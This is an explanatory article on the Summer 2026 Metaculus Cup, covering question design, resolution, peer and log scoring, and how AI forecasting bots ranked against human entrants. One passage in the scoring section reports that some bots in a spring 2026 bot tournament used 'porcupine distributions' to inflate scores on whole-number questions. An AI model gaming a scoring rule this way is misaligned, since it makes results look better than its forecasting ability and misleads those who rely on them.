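# The Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup: how the forecasting contest works and how AI bots competed in it

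## What the Metaculus Cup is

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest that Metaculus, an American forecasting website, runs three times a year. People and AI programs assign probabilities to real events, such as the result of an election or the outbreak of a war, and earn points once the outcomes are known. In the season that ended in September 2026, AI systems took the first two places. The news agency AFP reported in October that no AI had won before.

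In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) wrote that AI now equals or beats the best humans at traditional forecasting questions, citing the Cup and ForecastBench, a separate test of AI forecasters. How well the Cup supports this claim depends on what sort of contest it is and whom the winners had to beat.

### Metaculus and its forecasts

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched Metaculus in 2015. It is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter binds it to stated public aims. Some of its funding has come from grants, including $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. It runs forecasting tournaments with nonprofits, government agencies and other organisations. Anyone can sign up and forecast, and Metaculus says it has settled more than 11,000 questions.

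Users submit a probability forecast, which is a figure between 0 and 100% for how likely an event is, usually by a set date. Metaculus explains the idea to newcomers using the example of a recession. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the United States enters a recession within 12 months, other people can hold her to that number and deadline, whereas a pundit who warns of a big risk of recession "sometime soon" can hardly turn out wrong.

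Even so, her skill can only be judged over many forecasts. If no recession comes, she was not exactly wrong, since she gave that a 40% chance. One test is calibration, which means that about 70% of the events she gave a 70% chance should happen. Metaculus reports in *Less Noise, More Truth* that its users' combined forecasts meet this standard. But calibration alone is not enough. Of the yes-or-no questions that Metaculus set for AI programs in spring 2026, 33% came out Yes, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*. Someone who answered 33% to every one of them would have been perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would have been useless. A good forecaster also has to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The Cup's scoring, which compares each entrant's probabilities with everyone else's, rewards both abilities.

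Forecasters on Metaculus enter probabilities and, as Metaculus stresses, stake no money. On a prediction market such as Kalshi or Polymarket, people trade shares that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, and the share price works as the market's probability. If the shares cost 40 cents and a trader believes the chance is 60%, she buys, which tends to push the price up. On Metaculus she would enter 60%. A bad forecast there lowers her score and, at most, loses her a share of a prize.

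Prediction markets and Metaculus also produce different records. A trader who agrees with the market price has little reason to trade, and her earnings depend on how much money she brought as well as on her judgment. On Metaculus, every participant states a probability, including those who agree with the crowd, and Metaculus scores every forecast on a settled question. That makes it fairly simple to compare an amateur with a computer program. Metaculus sees advantages and disadvantages in its own approach, and would like people to use prediction markets more too.

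### The parts of the contest

A Metaculus question is an uncertain outcome with written rules for deciding it. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, because people could argue forever about the answer. A usable question on a similar theme is what score the country will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. Some questions take a yes or no, others a number, a date or a choice from a list. The Cup covers events much nearer than 2050. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, gives the examples of who would win the coming elections in Nepal and whether the United States would attack Iran. A season has about fifty questions.

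Resolution is the official ruling on how a question turned out. Metaculus's administrators make this ruling using the criteria published with the question. One question, for instance, was whether the US unemployment rate would stay above 5% through November 2021. The rate dropped below 5% before then, so the question resolved No. If the facts stay unclear, or events overturn an assumption behind the question, the administrators can void it, and nobody gets a score.

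Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a Community Prediction. This is the median, or middle value, of the forecasts, with more weight given to recent ones. Metaculus illustrates it with three imaginary forecasters. On the first day, Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the Community Prediction is 70%. Cedar joins on the second day with 20%, which lowers it to 60%. Bailey withdraws after the third day, leaving only 80% and 20%, and the Community Prediction falls to 50%.

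Combined forecasts like this tend to beat most of the people who contribute to them, because individual mistakes partly cancel out. In a yearly contest connected with the blog Astral Codex Ten, the Community Prediction reached the 99.5th percentile of entrants in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024, according to Metaculus. Metaculus leaves AI programs out of the calculation by default, so the Community Prediction reflects human judgment to the extent that people forecast without consulting an AI.

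A bot is an account whose forecasts come from software, with no person deciding each one. Today's bots use language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. The model needs another program, called a scaffold, to fetch the open questions, look up the news, pass both to the model and send its answer back to Metaculus.

One of Metaculus's own bots, metac-gpt-5-1-high+asknews, is named after its components: OpenAI's model GPT-5.1, set to a high level of reasoning effort, and the news search service AskNews. The scaffold collects news on the question, puts it into a prompt of about 30 lines, has the model forecast five times and submits a combination of the five answers. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran 65 bots, nearly all on this general pattern, with different models. Outside developers often build far more elaborate scaffolds, and the extra work seems to improve the forecasts. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting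 in 2026* (2026) estimates that a good scaffold helps a bot about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, so a bot's place in the standings reflects its scaffold as well as its language model.

A Pro Forecaster is a person with a strong record whom Metaculus pays to forecast. One is Peter Wildeford, who co-founded the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and forecasts on subjects including AI, nuclear risks and Ukraine. Pros have also forecast respiratory disease for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in monthly reports. In July 2026 Metaculus said that every Pro has forecast on at least 176 resolved questions, and the median Pro on more than 900. It was replying to a critic who had implied that it simply picks whoever did best in the last quarter. Metaculus estimates that every current Pro has ranked in the top 0.1% of forecasters on the site.

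### From the Quarterly Cup to the Metaculus Cup

The series began in July 2023 as the Quarterly Cup, a three-month contest on current events. Metaculus had earlier run separate Beginner and Breaking News tournaments, but the new contest was for forecasters of all experience levels. Metaculus promised to open new questions and resolve at least one every week, so that newcomers would soon find out how they were doing. That season's news included a coup in Niger and the end of the Black Sea grain deal. A research team used the first Quarterly Cup to test how well a language model could forecast.

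The early seasons offered little or no prize money. The winners of the first season each got a Metaculus-branded hat (Metaculus, 2023). Metaculus' *Q4 2023 Quarterly Cup* (2023) listed a prize pool of $0. Metaculus (2024) named the top three of 715 entrants for the first quarter of 2024, and the rewards were medals, bragging rights and merchandise.

On 2 May 2025 Metaculus announced the Metaculus Cup, which replaced the quarterly schedule with three seasons a year, in spring, summer and fall. Each season lasted about four months and now had a $5,000 prize pool. Metaculus planned to open an average of four questions each Monday, and more if news events warranted it. The first season ran from 5 May to 1 September 2025.

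The format has changed little since then. The current season runs from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027 and again has a $5,000 prize pool. Metaculus has added a guest forecaster for the community to try to beat. The guest in summer 2026 was the journalist Dylan Matthews, and Metaculus (2026) opened a forecasting question on whether the community would beat him. This fall's guest is the Spanish data journalist Kiko Llaneras, and Metaculus (2026) will add $2,500 to the prize pool if the Community Prediction finishes ahead of him.

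Entrants range from people making their first forecast to veterans with years of results on the site. They now also include bots from Preseen and Mantic, two start-ups that build AI forecasters. Metaculus counted 551 forecasters in the summer 2025 season, 539 in fall 2025 and 1,130 in spring 2026.

Only 51, 42 and 54 of these people forecast on more than 75% of the questions, so the doubling of the field in spring 2026 added few regular forecasters. Rank depends on the sum of an entrant's scores, and a skipped question counts as zero, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*. A casual entrant therefore has little chance of finishing near the top, however good their few forecasts are. In practice, the winner of a season has beaten about fifty serious rivals rather than a thousand.

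### The Cup and FutureEval

Metaculus also runs bot-only contests, which reports often confuse with the Cup. These contests belong to FutureEval, its programme for testing AI forecasters. The programme began in July 2024 with the first of four quarterly tournaments, each with $30,000 in prizes, as Metaculus announced in *Launching the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series Q3*. It was called the AI Forecasting Benchmark until February 2026, and older articles use that name.

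FutureEval has three parts, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026). The first is a leaderboard on which Metaculus compares the major AI models, running them all with one fixed prompt. The second is the bot tournaments, where outside developers compete for prizes with their own bots. The third is a set of human baselines from the Metaculus community and Pro Forecasters.

The main bot tournament runs on roughly the same calendar as the Cup, so the two are easy to confuse. Its rules on automation are stricter. Metaculus forbids any human in the loop, requires a comment explaining the reasoning behind each forecast, and reserves the right to inspect a developer's code. There is also MiniBench, a $1,000 contest that restarts every two weeks, with about 60 questions that software writes and resolves.

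| | Metaculus Cup | FutureEval's main bot tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Who forecasts | People and bots | Bots; Pros answer a sample of the questions for comparison |
| Questions per season | About 50 | 300 to 500 |
| Time to forecast | Up to the whole season, with updates | An hour and a half per question (spring 2026) |
| Prize pool | $5,000, for people only | $50,000, for bot makers |

Bots can't win money in the Cup, but Metaculus (2026) recommends it to developers as a way to measure their bots against human entrants. The bots cassi and manticAI finished in the top ten of the spring 2026 bot tournament. Both were also in the top five of the summer Cup on 20 August, according to the leaderboard reproduced in Robert de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

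The two contests gave seemingly opposite results for the same summer. In the Cup, bots came first and second. For FutureEval, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that a team of ten Pros outscored a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. That gap is so small that, if the two teams had been equally good, chance alone would have produced one at least as large about 94 times in 100. In the individual rankings, though, Pros took the first four places and six of the top ten, in a season with 274 bots.

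The headlines that bots won the Metaculus Cup and that Pros beat bots at Metaculus can both be accurate, because the human opponents were different. The Cup's human field is whoever signs up and keeps forecasting, while FutureEval's is a small group of Pros that Metaculus chose for their forecasting records. In FutureEval's team comparison, the bots faced the combined forecast of all ten Pros, which is usually harder to beat than one person's.

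## How the questions were chosen, opened and resolved

The Cup gives people far longer than the hour and a half per question that bots get in FutureEval's main tournament. Cup questions arrive a few at a time, usually with a weekend's notice, and people can revise their forecasts on open questions whenever the news changes.

### From proposal to opening

Metaculus decides which questions to launch, but anyone can propose one. When Metaculus announced the Cup in 2025, it invited submissions and offered medals to people whose questions attracted forecasters. This probably favors subjects in the news that people like to argue about. A season's questions are therefore not a random sample of future events, and someone who follows wars and elections closely has an advantage.

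The announcement also said that Metaculus would mark a batch of questions "Upcoming" at 17:00 UTC each Friday and open them for forecasting on Monday. People could use the weekend to prepare and to give feedback. Loopholes are easier to fix before a question opens, because rewording it after people have forecast would change the event to which they gave a probability. Metaculus could also add questions midweek when news broke.

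Each question has an opening date, a closing date after which it takes no more forecasts, and a scheduled resolution date. *Will the Strait of Hormuz be closed before 2026?*, by the Metaculus user ADQ (2025), was about the narrow sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. It was open to forecasts from 17 July to 31 December 2025 and was due to be resolved on the last day. The Community Prediction, from 60 forecasters, was 2%. Shipping through the strait came to a standstill in 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, but that was too late to count.

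Cup questions often close early, though some stay open all season. Early closing brings results sooner but penalises people who put off forecasting, because a forecast earns points for the time it stands.

Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for the first days of a question, so the earliest forecasters have to work out a number for themselves. For example, when 19 people had forecast on whether the community would beat Dylan Matthews in the summer 2026 Cup, Metaculus was not due to reveal the combined figure until the following week. Once the figure is public, anyone can copy it. In its tips for the summer 2025 season, Metaculus told entrants to check the comments and community forecasts for ideas and to update their own forecasts as new information came in.

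Updating a forecast can matter a great deal. One Metaculus question was whether electric vehicles would pass 10% of new light vehicle sales in the United States before October 2025. The Community Prediction rose from about 9% to 60% in a week. Anyone who forecast 9% and did not update would have had a badly outdated forecast for the rest of the question.

### The summer 2026 season

The summer 2026 season ran from about May to about the start of September. Metaculus runs its main bot tournament on the same calendar as the Cup, and it planned for the summer bot tournament to have questions through early September. A four-month season ending then would have started in early May. The Cup was still in progress on 20 August, the date of the leaderboard in de Neufville's post.

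The fall season officially began on Friday 28 August, so Metaculus seems to have kept the Friday preview and opened the first questions on Monday 31 August.

The planned average of four questions a week is hard to reconcile with the size of a season. Summer 2025 lasted exactly 17 weeks, so four a week would have produced 68 questions. A season of about fifty questions averages roughly three a week. For fall 2026, Metaculus promises a new batch of questions every week but does not say how many.

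### What forecasters submit

What a forecaster enters depends on the format of the question. In autumn 2026, Metaculus had questions open in all of its main formats:

| Format | What the forecaster submits | Example | Community Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | One probability | Will the US and Iran return to war before December 2026? | 35% |
| Multiple choice | A probability for every option, adding up to 100% | How many executions will the US carry out in 2026? | 41% for exactly 41; about 25% each for 40 and for more than 41; 7.5% for 39; 2% for fewer than 39 |
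| Numeric | A curve that spreads probability over a range of numbers | How much US online spending will Adobe report for Cyber Monday? | $15.2 billion |
| Date | The same kind of curve, over a range of dates | When will Anthropic first sell shares to the public? | 21 November 2026 |

The options in a multiple-choice question have to cover every possible outcome without overlapping, so those for executions run from "fewer than 39" to "more than 41". Only the probability on the correct option counts, so forecasters get no credit for being close. If the answer is 41, two forecasters who gave it the same small probability score the same, even if one put nearly everything else on 40 and the other on "fewer than 39".

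A near miss lowers a forecaster's score less on a numeric question, because a curve that peaks at one value normally leaves a fair amount of probability on nearby values. Metaculus displays the median of the combined curve as a single figure. In the Adobe example, the community thought spending was equally likely to come in above or below $15.2 billion. Two forecasters with the same median can still get very different scores. The one with the wider curve scores better if the result is far from the median and worse if it is close to it.

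A numeric question can also yield more information than a yes-or-no question on the same subject. In the summer, Metaculus asked whether the community would beat Matthews. In the fall, it asked by how many points Kiko Llaneras would beat the Community Prediction. The share of a forecaster's curve above zero is the chance she gives Llaneras of winning, and the curve also shows whether she expects a narrow or a wide margin.

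Metaculus sometimes groups related questions, and these groups can look like multiple-choice questions. One group covered which chess players would qualify for the 2026 Candidates Tournament, which decides who challenges the world champion. The Community Prediction was 99.9% for Anish Giri, 99.8% for R Praggnanandhaa and 99% for Hikaru Nakamura. These figures add up to more than 100% because several players can qualify, so each has a separate yes-or-no question.

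### Shipping, data centres and Ebola

In June 2026, after a ceasefire in the war, hardly any ships were passing through the Strait of Hormuz. The Metaculus question *Will shipping traffic through the Strait of Hormuz return to normal* would resolve Yes if traffic was normal on even one day before the end of August. Users attached news stories and arguments to the question and marked each as making a Yes more or less likely. They listed a deal to end the war and reopen the strait as a reason for Yes, and the time needed to clear mines and the high cost of insuring ships as reasons for No. On 20 June the BBC reported that the strait had closed again.

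The Community Prediction on Metaculus was 68% when 54 people had forecast on the question. Eventually 157 people forecast on it, and it resolved Yes. Its deadline fits the summer Cup, but Metaculus runs other contests over the same months and mixes all their questions in its general feed, so the deadline alone doesn't show that this was a Cup question.

Forecasting questions need precise wording. On 14 July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, blocked the construction of new large data centres for up to a year. This was the first statewide moratorium of its kind in the country, according to the Associated Press (Izaguirre, 2026). If someone had proposed the question "Will New York ban data centres in 2026?", forecasters would have disagreed about whether a temporary halt to the largest projects counted as a ban.

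Metaculus had a more precise question open that autumn, too late for the summer Cup, on whether Loudoun County, Virginia, would pause final approvals for new data centres and substations before 16 December 2026. The Community Prediction was 66%, from 87 forecasters. An administrator resolving it needs to check one county, one kind of decision and one date. The result could still be unclear if, for example, the county paused approvals for data centres but not for substations. The ruling would then depend on the detailed criteria beneath the headline.

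Questions about disease outbreaks have to specify whose count to use. Metaculus' *How many deaths will be attributed to the 2026 Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak* (2026) was a numeric question about a single province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ituri. It resolved to the figure that Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, had reported by 31 May. The question was part of MiniBench, the two-week contest for bots, not the Cup. The Community Prediction was 187 deaths and the result was 301.

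The question covered only one province, so a forecaster who missed that restriction and worked from national figures would have estimated too high. Of the 64 new cases that the DRC reported on 2 September, 39 were in Ituri and 25 were in other provinces, according to *Ebola disease outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda* (2026), a regular summary from the European Union's disease agency, ECDC.

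In this case, though, most people underestimated how fast the epidemic would grow, so their mistakes could not cancel out in a combined forecast. On another Metaculus question, about the total number of confirmed cases in the outbreak, the combined estimate of nine forecasters was at one point 1,442 for 1 September. By that date the Democratic Republic of the Congo alone had 6,250.

### Disputed wording and annulled questions

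The word "normal" in the Hormuz question could easily have caused a dispute, because shipping can recover by one measure and not by another. A similar question on the prediction market Kalshi, *When will traffic at the Strait of Hormuz return to normal?* (2026), defines normal as a seven-day average of more than 60 ship transits in the International Monetary Fund's PortWatch data, while the Metaculus question required only one normal day.

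Suppose both sites had set the threshold at 60 ships. If 50 ships passed through on each of six days and 70 on the seventh, Metaculus's question would resolve Yes. Kalshi's average would be about 53, so its market would stay open. A forecaster who confused the two definitions could lose points even with a perfect understanding of the war.

When the criteria do not settle a case, Metaculus's administrators must either make a ruling that some entrants will think wrong or annul the question. Either choice can affect the standings. Suppose two rivals forecast 90% and 60% on a disputed question and never change their forecasts. Under the Cup's scoring, the first gains about 40 points on the second if the ruling is Yes, and loses almost 140 to the second if it is No. If the administrators annul the question, neither gains anything on the other.

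Those amounts are large enough that a single contested ruling could have changed the order of the top five in the summer 2026 season. On 20 August, the bot laertes was in first place with 661 points, 40 more than the forecaster benshindel in second and 128 more than manticAI in fifth.

The ruling may also come after the event. Metaculus can then move a question's closing date to an earlier date, so that people who forecast after hearing the news get no credit for it. Anyone comparing forecasts has to distinguish between these dates. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), a collection of forecasts by experts, AI systems and the Metaculus community, uses the date on which Metaculus recorded the ruling.

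Questions with a deadline also tend to resolve Yes early and No late. The Hormuz question would have resolved Yes after one day of normal shipping in July, but it could not have resolved No until the end of August. A mid-season leaderboard is therefore likely to include too many Yes results, which raises the scores of forecasters who lean toward Yes.

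## How forecasts were turned into points

Entrants in the Cup earn points by giving more probability than their rivals to what happens. For each question, Metaculus calculates every entrant's peer score and averages it over the time the question was due to be open. It then adds up each entrant's results for the season.

As far as Metaculus's published rules show, it scored the summer 2026 season by the sum of peer scores. This has been its standard tournament method since March 2024, and it applies to any contest whose own page does not set another (Metaculus, 2025). When Metaculus launched the Cup in 2025, it also promised to average scores over time. On Metaculus's question about whether the community would beat Dylan Matthews in the summer season, users judged his chances by his average peer score.

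### From a probability to a peer score

The calculation starts with the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome:

log score = ln(P)

If she gave an event an 80% chance, P is 0.8 if it happened and 0.2 if it did not. On a multiple-choice question, P is the probability she gave the correct option. The logarithm of 1 is 0 and the logarithms of smaller numbers are negative, so 0 is the best possible log score on these questions. A 0% forecast for the actual outcome would score minus infinity, but on yes-or-no questions Metaculus only accepts forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

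A log score on its own reveals little about skill, because some questions are much easier than others. Metaculus therefore compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question:

peer score = 100 × (own log score − average log score of the other forecasters)

Suppose Ana gives an event an 80% chance, Omar 60% and Lena 50%, and the event happens. Ana's log score is −0.223, and the average of Omar's and Lena's is −0.602. Ana's score is 0.379 higher than that average, and multiplying the difference by 100 gives her a peer score of +37.9.

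| | Forecast | Log score if it happens | Peer score if it happens | Peer score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | −0.223 | +37.9 | −80.5 |
| Omar | 60% | −0.511 | −5.3 | +23.5 |
| Lena | 50% | −0.693 | −32.6 | +57.0 |

Peer scores on a question add up to zero, because one forecaster's lead over another is the other's deficit. If the event happens, Omar loses points even though he thought it more likely than not, because the other two did better on average. If the event does not happen, Lena gains 57 points with a forecast of 50%.

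The same formula can take another form:

peer score = 100 × ln(P ÷ G)

G is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the other forecasters gave to the outcome. For Ana, it is the square root of 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.55. A peer score of +13 means that a forecaster gave the outcome a probability about 1.14 times G, such as 57% when G is 50%.

One bad forecast can raise everyone else's score. If 50 people give an event an 80% chance, one person gives it 1%, and it happens, the 50 get almost 9 points each. That puts them further ahead of anyone who skipped the question but doesn't change the order among them.

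By this formula, nobody can gain or lose more than 691 points on a yes-or-no question. Metaculus's FAQ lists the limit as 996, which is what base-2 logarithms would give.

Before it adopted peer scores, Metaculus compared forecasters with the Community Prediction. The Community Prediction is hard to beat, so most people had negative scores, and Metaculus found that this demoralised many of them and discouraged people from entering tournaments. The average peer score, by contrast, is zero by construction. Metaculus credits the forecaster Nuño Sempere with first suggesting peer scores. Tournaments switched to them in March 2024, so totals from the first Quarterly Cups are not comparable with today's.

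### The adjustment for numeric questions

On numeric and date questions, forecasters submit a curve, and Metaculus uses its height at the result in place of a probability:

log score = ln(height of the curve at the result)

Metaculus scales the curves so that a flat curve across the question's whole range has a height of 1. Suppose the range is 0 to 100 and Ana spreads her probability evenly between 40 and 60. That is a fifth of the range, so her curve has a height of 5 there and 0 everywhere else. Metaculus adds 0.01 to the height of every curve to prevent infinitely bad scores, and caps the height at about 35.

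Numeric peer scores also seem to be half of what the ordinary formula would give:

numeric peer score = 100 × (own log score − average log score of the others) ÷ 2

Metaculus shows this division by 2 in its formula for the baseline score, a separate measure that compares a forecast with a know-nothing guess. There, the division is meant to give numeric and yes-or-no questions similar average scores. The published limits suggest that Metaculus also halves numeric peer scores. Without the division, the difference between heights of 35 and 0.01 would be worth 816 points, but Metaculus gives the maximum numeric peer score as 408, half that amount.

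If the result is 50, Ana scores about +80 against a single rival who submitted a flat curve. If it is 61, she scores about −230. She would get the same score if the result were 95, because the score depends only on the height of the curve at the result. Metaculus considered a rule that gives credit for being close, but its users were fairly evenly split in a survey, and it kept the existing method.

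Scoring by height creates a loophole when the answer must be a whole number. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, some developers had their bots put all the probability in tall spikes on the whole numbers. Metaculus calls this a "porcupine distribution" and says it inflates a bot's score without showing forecasting accuracy. People can't easily do this because they enter their curves by clicking on a screen. When Metaculus notices the problem, it converts the question to a format with separate whole-number answers, as it did for one about Airbus's monthly aircraft deliveries. Many of the converted questions were also on the main site, so the trick may have been possible in the Cup too.

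### Averaging over time

Ana's +37.9 assumes that she forecast 80% as soon as the question opened and left it there. Metaculus actually works out a peer score for every moment and then takes the average:

question score = average peer score from the opening to the scheduled close, with 0 for any time without a forecast

A forecast that stands for a day counts 24 times as much as one that stands for an hour. The share of the period during which a forecaster had a forecast standing is called coverage:

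coverage = time with a forecast standing ÷ length of the scoring period

Suppose Ana enters halfway through, so her coverage is 50%. She scores 0 for the first half and +37.9 for the second, so she averages +18.9.

Ana's absence also helps Omar. In the first half he is compared only with Lena, and his 60% scores 18.2 points against her 50%. Over the whole question he averages +6.5 and Lena −25.4. Ana's lead over Omar shrinks from 43 points to 12, although all three gave the same probabilities as before.

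Before March 2024, Metaculus used coverage as a multiplier when ranking entrants, but the formula for the season total no longer includes it as a separate factor. Now a forecaster who starts late scores 0 for the time before their first forecast. Starting late also reduces the loss from a bad forecast, so Ana would have lost about 40 points instead of 80 if the event had not happened. Entering early helps only people who can expect to do better than average.

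A forecaster can wait for the Community Prediction to appear, usually after two or three days, and copy it. The Community Prediction averages 14.8 peer points per question across Metaculus and has ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. On a question open for 30 days, someone who waits three days misses only a tenth of the scoring period. Metaculus can discourage this by giving extra weight to the days before the Community Prediction appears, up to all of a question's coverage.

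Updating matters as much as entering early. Suppose two people both give an event a 20% chance on a question that is open for 60 days. On day 30, news raises the chance to 90%. One of them updates immediately and the other ten days later, and the event happens on the last day. The slower forecaster is about 150 points behind during those ten days. Averaged over the 60 days, the delay lowers that forecaster's score by 25 points.

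Forecasts can also go out of date when there is no news. A 30% forecast that an event will happen by the end of August should usually fall as the month passes without it. Metaculus acknowledges that people who forget to update may score badly for lack of time rather than poor judgment. It accepts this because it wants its published forecasts to be current. Bots can redo their forecasts every day, which may give them an advantage.

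### When a question resolves early

If the answer comes before the scheduled close, everyone scores 0 for the remaining time. For example, if the event happens a quarter of the way through the period and a forecaster was 40 points better than average until then, she gets 10 points.

Without this, forecasters could gain by exaggerating, though it looks unfair to people who were right. Metaculus gives the example of an employee forecasting whether he will be fired this year. He has a 20% chance of failing a performance review this week, which would get him fired immediately. If he passes, he still has a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. His honest forecast is 24% this week and, if he passes, 5% from then on.

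Suppose he enters 99% this week instead, and then 5%. If he is fired this week, and Metaculus averages only up to that point, his score depends entirely on the 99% forecast. If he isn't, that forecast barely affects his average over 52 weeks. When Metaculus compared the two strategies using its baseline score, honest forecasts averaged 36 points without the zeros and exaggerated ones averaged 68. Adding the zeros changed those averages to 56 and 48.

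### Adding up the season

An entrant's total for the season is the sum of her question scores:

season total = sum of (question weight × question score)

Most questions have a weight of 1. Metaculus reduces the weight of questions whose answers are likely to be correlated, so that one event doesn't count several times. In its analysis of the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus said that all Cup questions had a weight of 1.

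Skipping many questions can hurt even a strong forecaster's ranking. On de Neufville's leaderboard, laertes had 661 points, which would be about 13 per question over a fifty-question season. A forecaster with that average who skips ten questions misses about 130 points, slightly more than the gap between first and fifth place on 20 August.

Ranking people by their average score would have favoured those who answered a few questions and got lucky. When Metaculus tried this while designing its site-wide leaderboards, the winners had forecast on fewer than five questions. When it then required at least 30, the winners had all answered between 30 and 40.

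The spring 2026 bot tournament ranked bots by their total points, so bots with the same average could finish in different places. Two of Preseen's bots averaged 18.3 points per question, but Preseen-Atlas finished second with 290 questions and Preseen-Chestnut finished fifth with 228.

Adding up scores gives weak forecasters a reason to skip questions. The average score among those who forecast on a question is zero, so anyone who expects to score below that is better off skipping it. Someone with no forecasts ranks above everyone with a negative total.

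When Metaculus announced the Cup, it said the scoring would reward "accuracy and consistency". In practice, consistency means forecasting early, keeping forecasts up to date and answering nearly every question for four months. A forecaster who stops for a holiday in July can finish far behind someone with equally good judgment who keeps forecasting.

### Why honest forecasts score best

The log score is what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they really believe. Suppose someone believes an event has probability p and enters q. Her expected log score is:

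p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and enters q, her expected log score changes at a rate of p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) as q increases. The rate is positive when q is below p, zero when they are equal and negative when q is above p, so her expected score is highest when she enters exactly what she believes. The peer score subtracts the average of other people's log scores, which doesn't change her best choice as long as her forecast doesn't influence theirs.

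The following table shows how many peer points a forecaster gains or loses by entering a figure other than 80% when she believes the chance is 80%.

| She enters | If the event happens | If it does not | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −13.4 | +40.5 | −2.6 |
| 90% | +11.8 | −69.3 | −4.4 |
| 99% | +21.3 | −299.6 | −42.9 |

Some rules that seem reasonable do not have this property. Suppose a forecast's score were the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and the question were whether a fair die will land on six. The honest answer, 17%, would average 0.72 points, while 5% would average 0.80 and 0% would average 0.83.

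The table also shows how many points a forecaster can lose by being confident and wrong. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one point if the event happens and loses 230 if it doesn't, so it is worth doing only if the chance of being wrong is below about 1 in 250. That loss is more than a third of the points laertes had earned by 20 August.

Other proper scoring rules penalize confident mistakes less. The Brier score, also common in forecasting research, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. A wrong forecast of 99.9% gets a penalty of 0.998, barely more than the 0.98 for a wrong forecast of 99%. Metaculus prefers the log score because it wants good forecasts of rare and important events, for which the difference between 1% and 0.1% can matter a lot.

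A weakness of peer scoring is that it gives forecasters no reason to help each other. A forecaster who posts a useful fact in the comments may improve her rivals' scores and so lower her own. The Cup's separate prize for comments, which Metaculus announced in 2025, gives forecasters an incentive to share anyway.

### If only first place matters

Honest forecasts maximise a forecaster's average score, but not always her chance of winning. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) warns that winner-take-all contests can push people to take big risks instead of reporting their true beliefs. It cites a 2007 study by Lichtendahl and Winkler, who modelled two forecasters competing on a single event, each wanting both a good score and a bonus for being the best.

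The effect can be large. Suppose a season has 50 unrelated questions and 51 entrants, and every entrant correctly believes that each event has an 80% chance of happening. If they all enter 80%, they all score zero, and breaking the tie at random would give each a 2% chance of winning.

Now suppose one of them enters 85% every time. She gains 6 points when an event happens and loses 29 when it doesn't, so her expected total is about −45. But she has about a 31% chance of coming first, which happens if at least 42 of the 50 events occur; otherwise she comes last. Exaggerating lowers her expected score but makes her about 15 times as likely to win.

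The temptation is even stronger near the end of a season. Suppose one question remains, a forecaster is 15 points behind the leader, and both believe the event has an 80% chance of happening. If both enter 80%, she is certain to finish second. If she enters 95% instead, she has an 80% chance of gaining about 17 points on the leader and winning.

If she is 100 points behind, no forecast above 80% can close the gap. She would have to enter about 45%, well below what she believes. She would then win the contest if the event did not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance.

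These examples overstate how much exaggeration would help in a real season. Entrants disagree, so honest forecasters already finish with different totals, and someone who is better informed than her rivals has less need to gamble. If several people exaggerate in the same direction, they also have to beat each other.

Metaculus advises people to enter their true beliefs on every question. It describes its tournament scoring as "effectively proper" for the top quarter of forecasters, provided there are enough independent questions. This claim is about prize money, which rises smoothly with an entrant's total score. It does not cover entrants who only want to finish first. Bot developers, who cannot win prize money in the Cup, may care more about rank than human entrants do.

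### Spot scores

A spot score uses the same formulas but counts only the forecast standing at one set time. By default, that is when Metaculus reveals the Community Prediction. Coverage is 100% if the person had a forecast at that time and 0% otherwise.

A spot score can depend heavily on when Metaculus takes it. Suppose again that Ana enters her 80% halfway through. She would get the full +37.9 if Metaculus took the score when the question closed, but nothing if it took the score a few days after the opening. The forecaster who reacted to the news ten days late would lose no points for the delay under a spot score at the close.

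Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* ranked entrants only on their forecasts as they stood at the end of 17 January, so later updates didn't affect their place. FutureEval's bot tournaments take spot scores when each question closes, and Metaculus says they don't normally require bots to update their forecasts.

For comparisons between two forecasters or teams, FutureEval uses a head-to-head score, which is a spot peer score with only one opponent:

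head-to-head score = 100 × ln(P of one side ÷ P of the other)

Wilson reported the Pros' summer 2026 lead of 0.26 points per question on this scale. The lead reflects how good the two teams' forecasts were at one moment. A Cup total also depends on how early entrants started, how quickly they updated and how many questions they answered, so it can't be compared directly with that lead.

Metaculus has also considered using something closer to spot scoring for people. One idea was a leaderboard based on each person's last forecast before the Community Prediction appeared. Another was to use the forecast each person had in place 10% of the way through a question. Either would let people forecast once without having to update, so their scores would depend more on judgment and less on how closely they followed the news.

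## Who could enter, who was ranked and who was paid

Both people and bots could enter the summer 2026 Cup, and Metaculus ranked them in a single list, but only people could win money. Most of these terms come from Metaculus's general competition rules, last modified in June 2025, which apply to any contest that does not set its own.

### How people entered

Anyone aged 13 or over can open a free account and start forecasting, even in the middle of a season. Each person can enter only once, and Metaculus disqualifies anyone who enters again under another email address or identity. Without this rule, a forecaster could enter several times, exaggerate the forecasts differently each time, and hope that one entry did well. People can compete as a team under one account only if the contest allows it.

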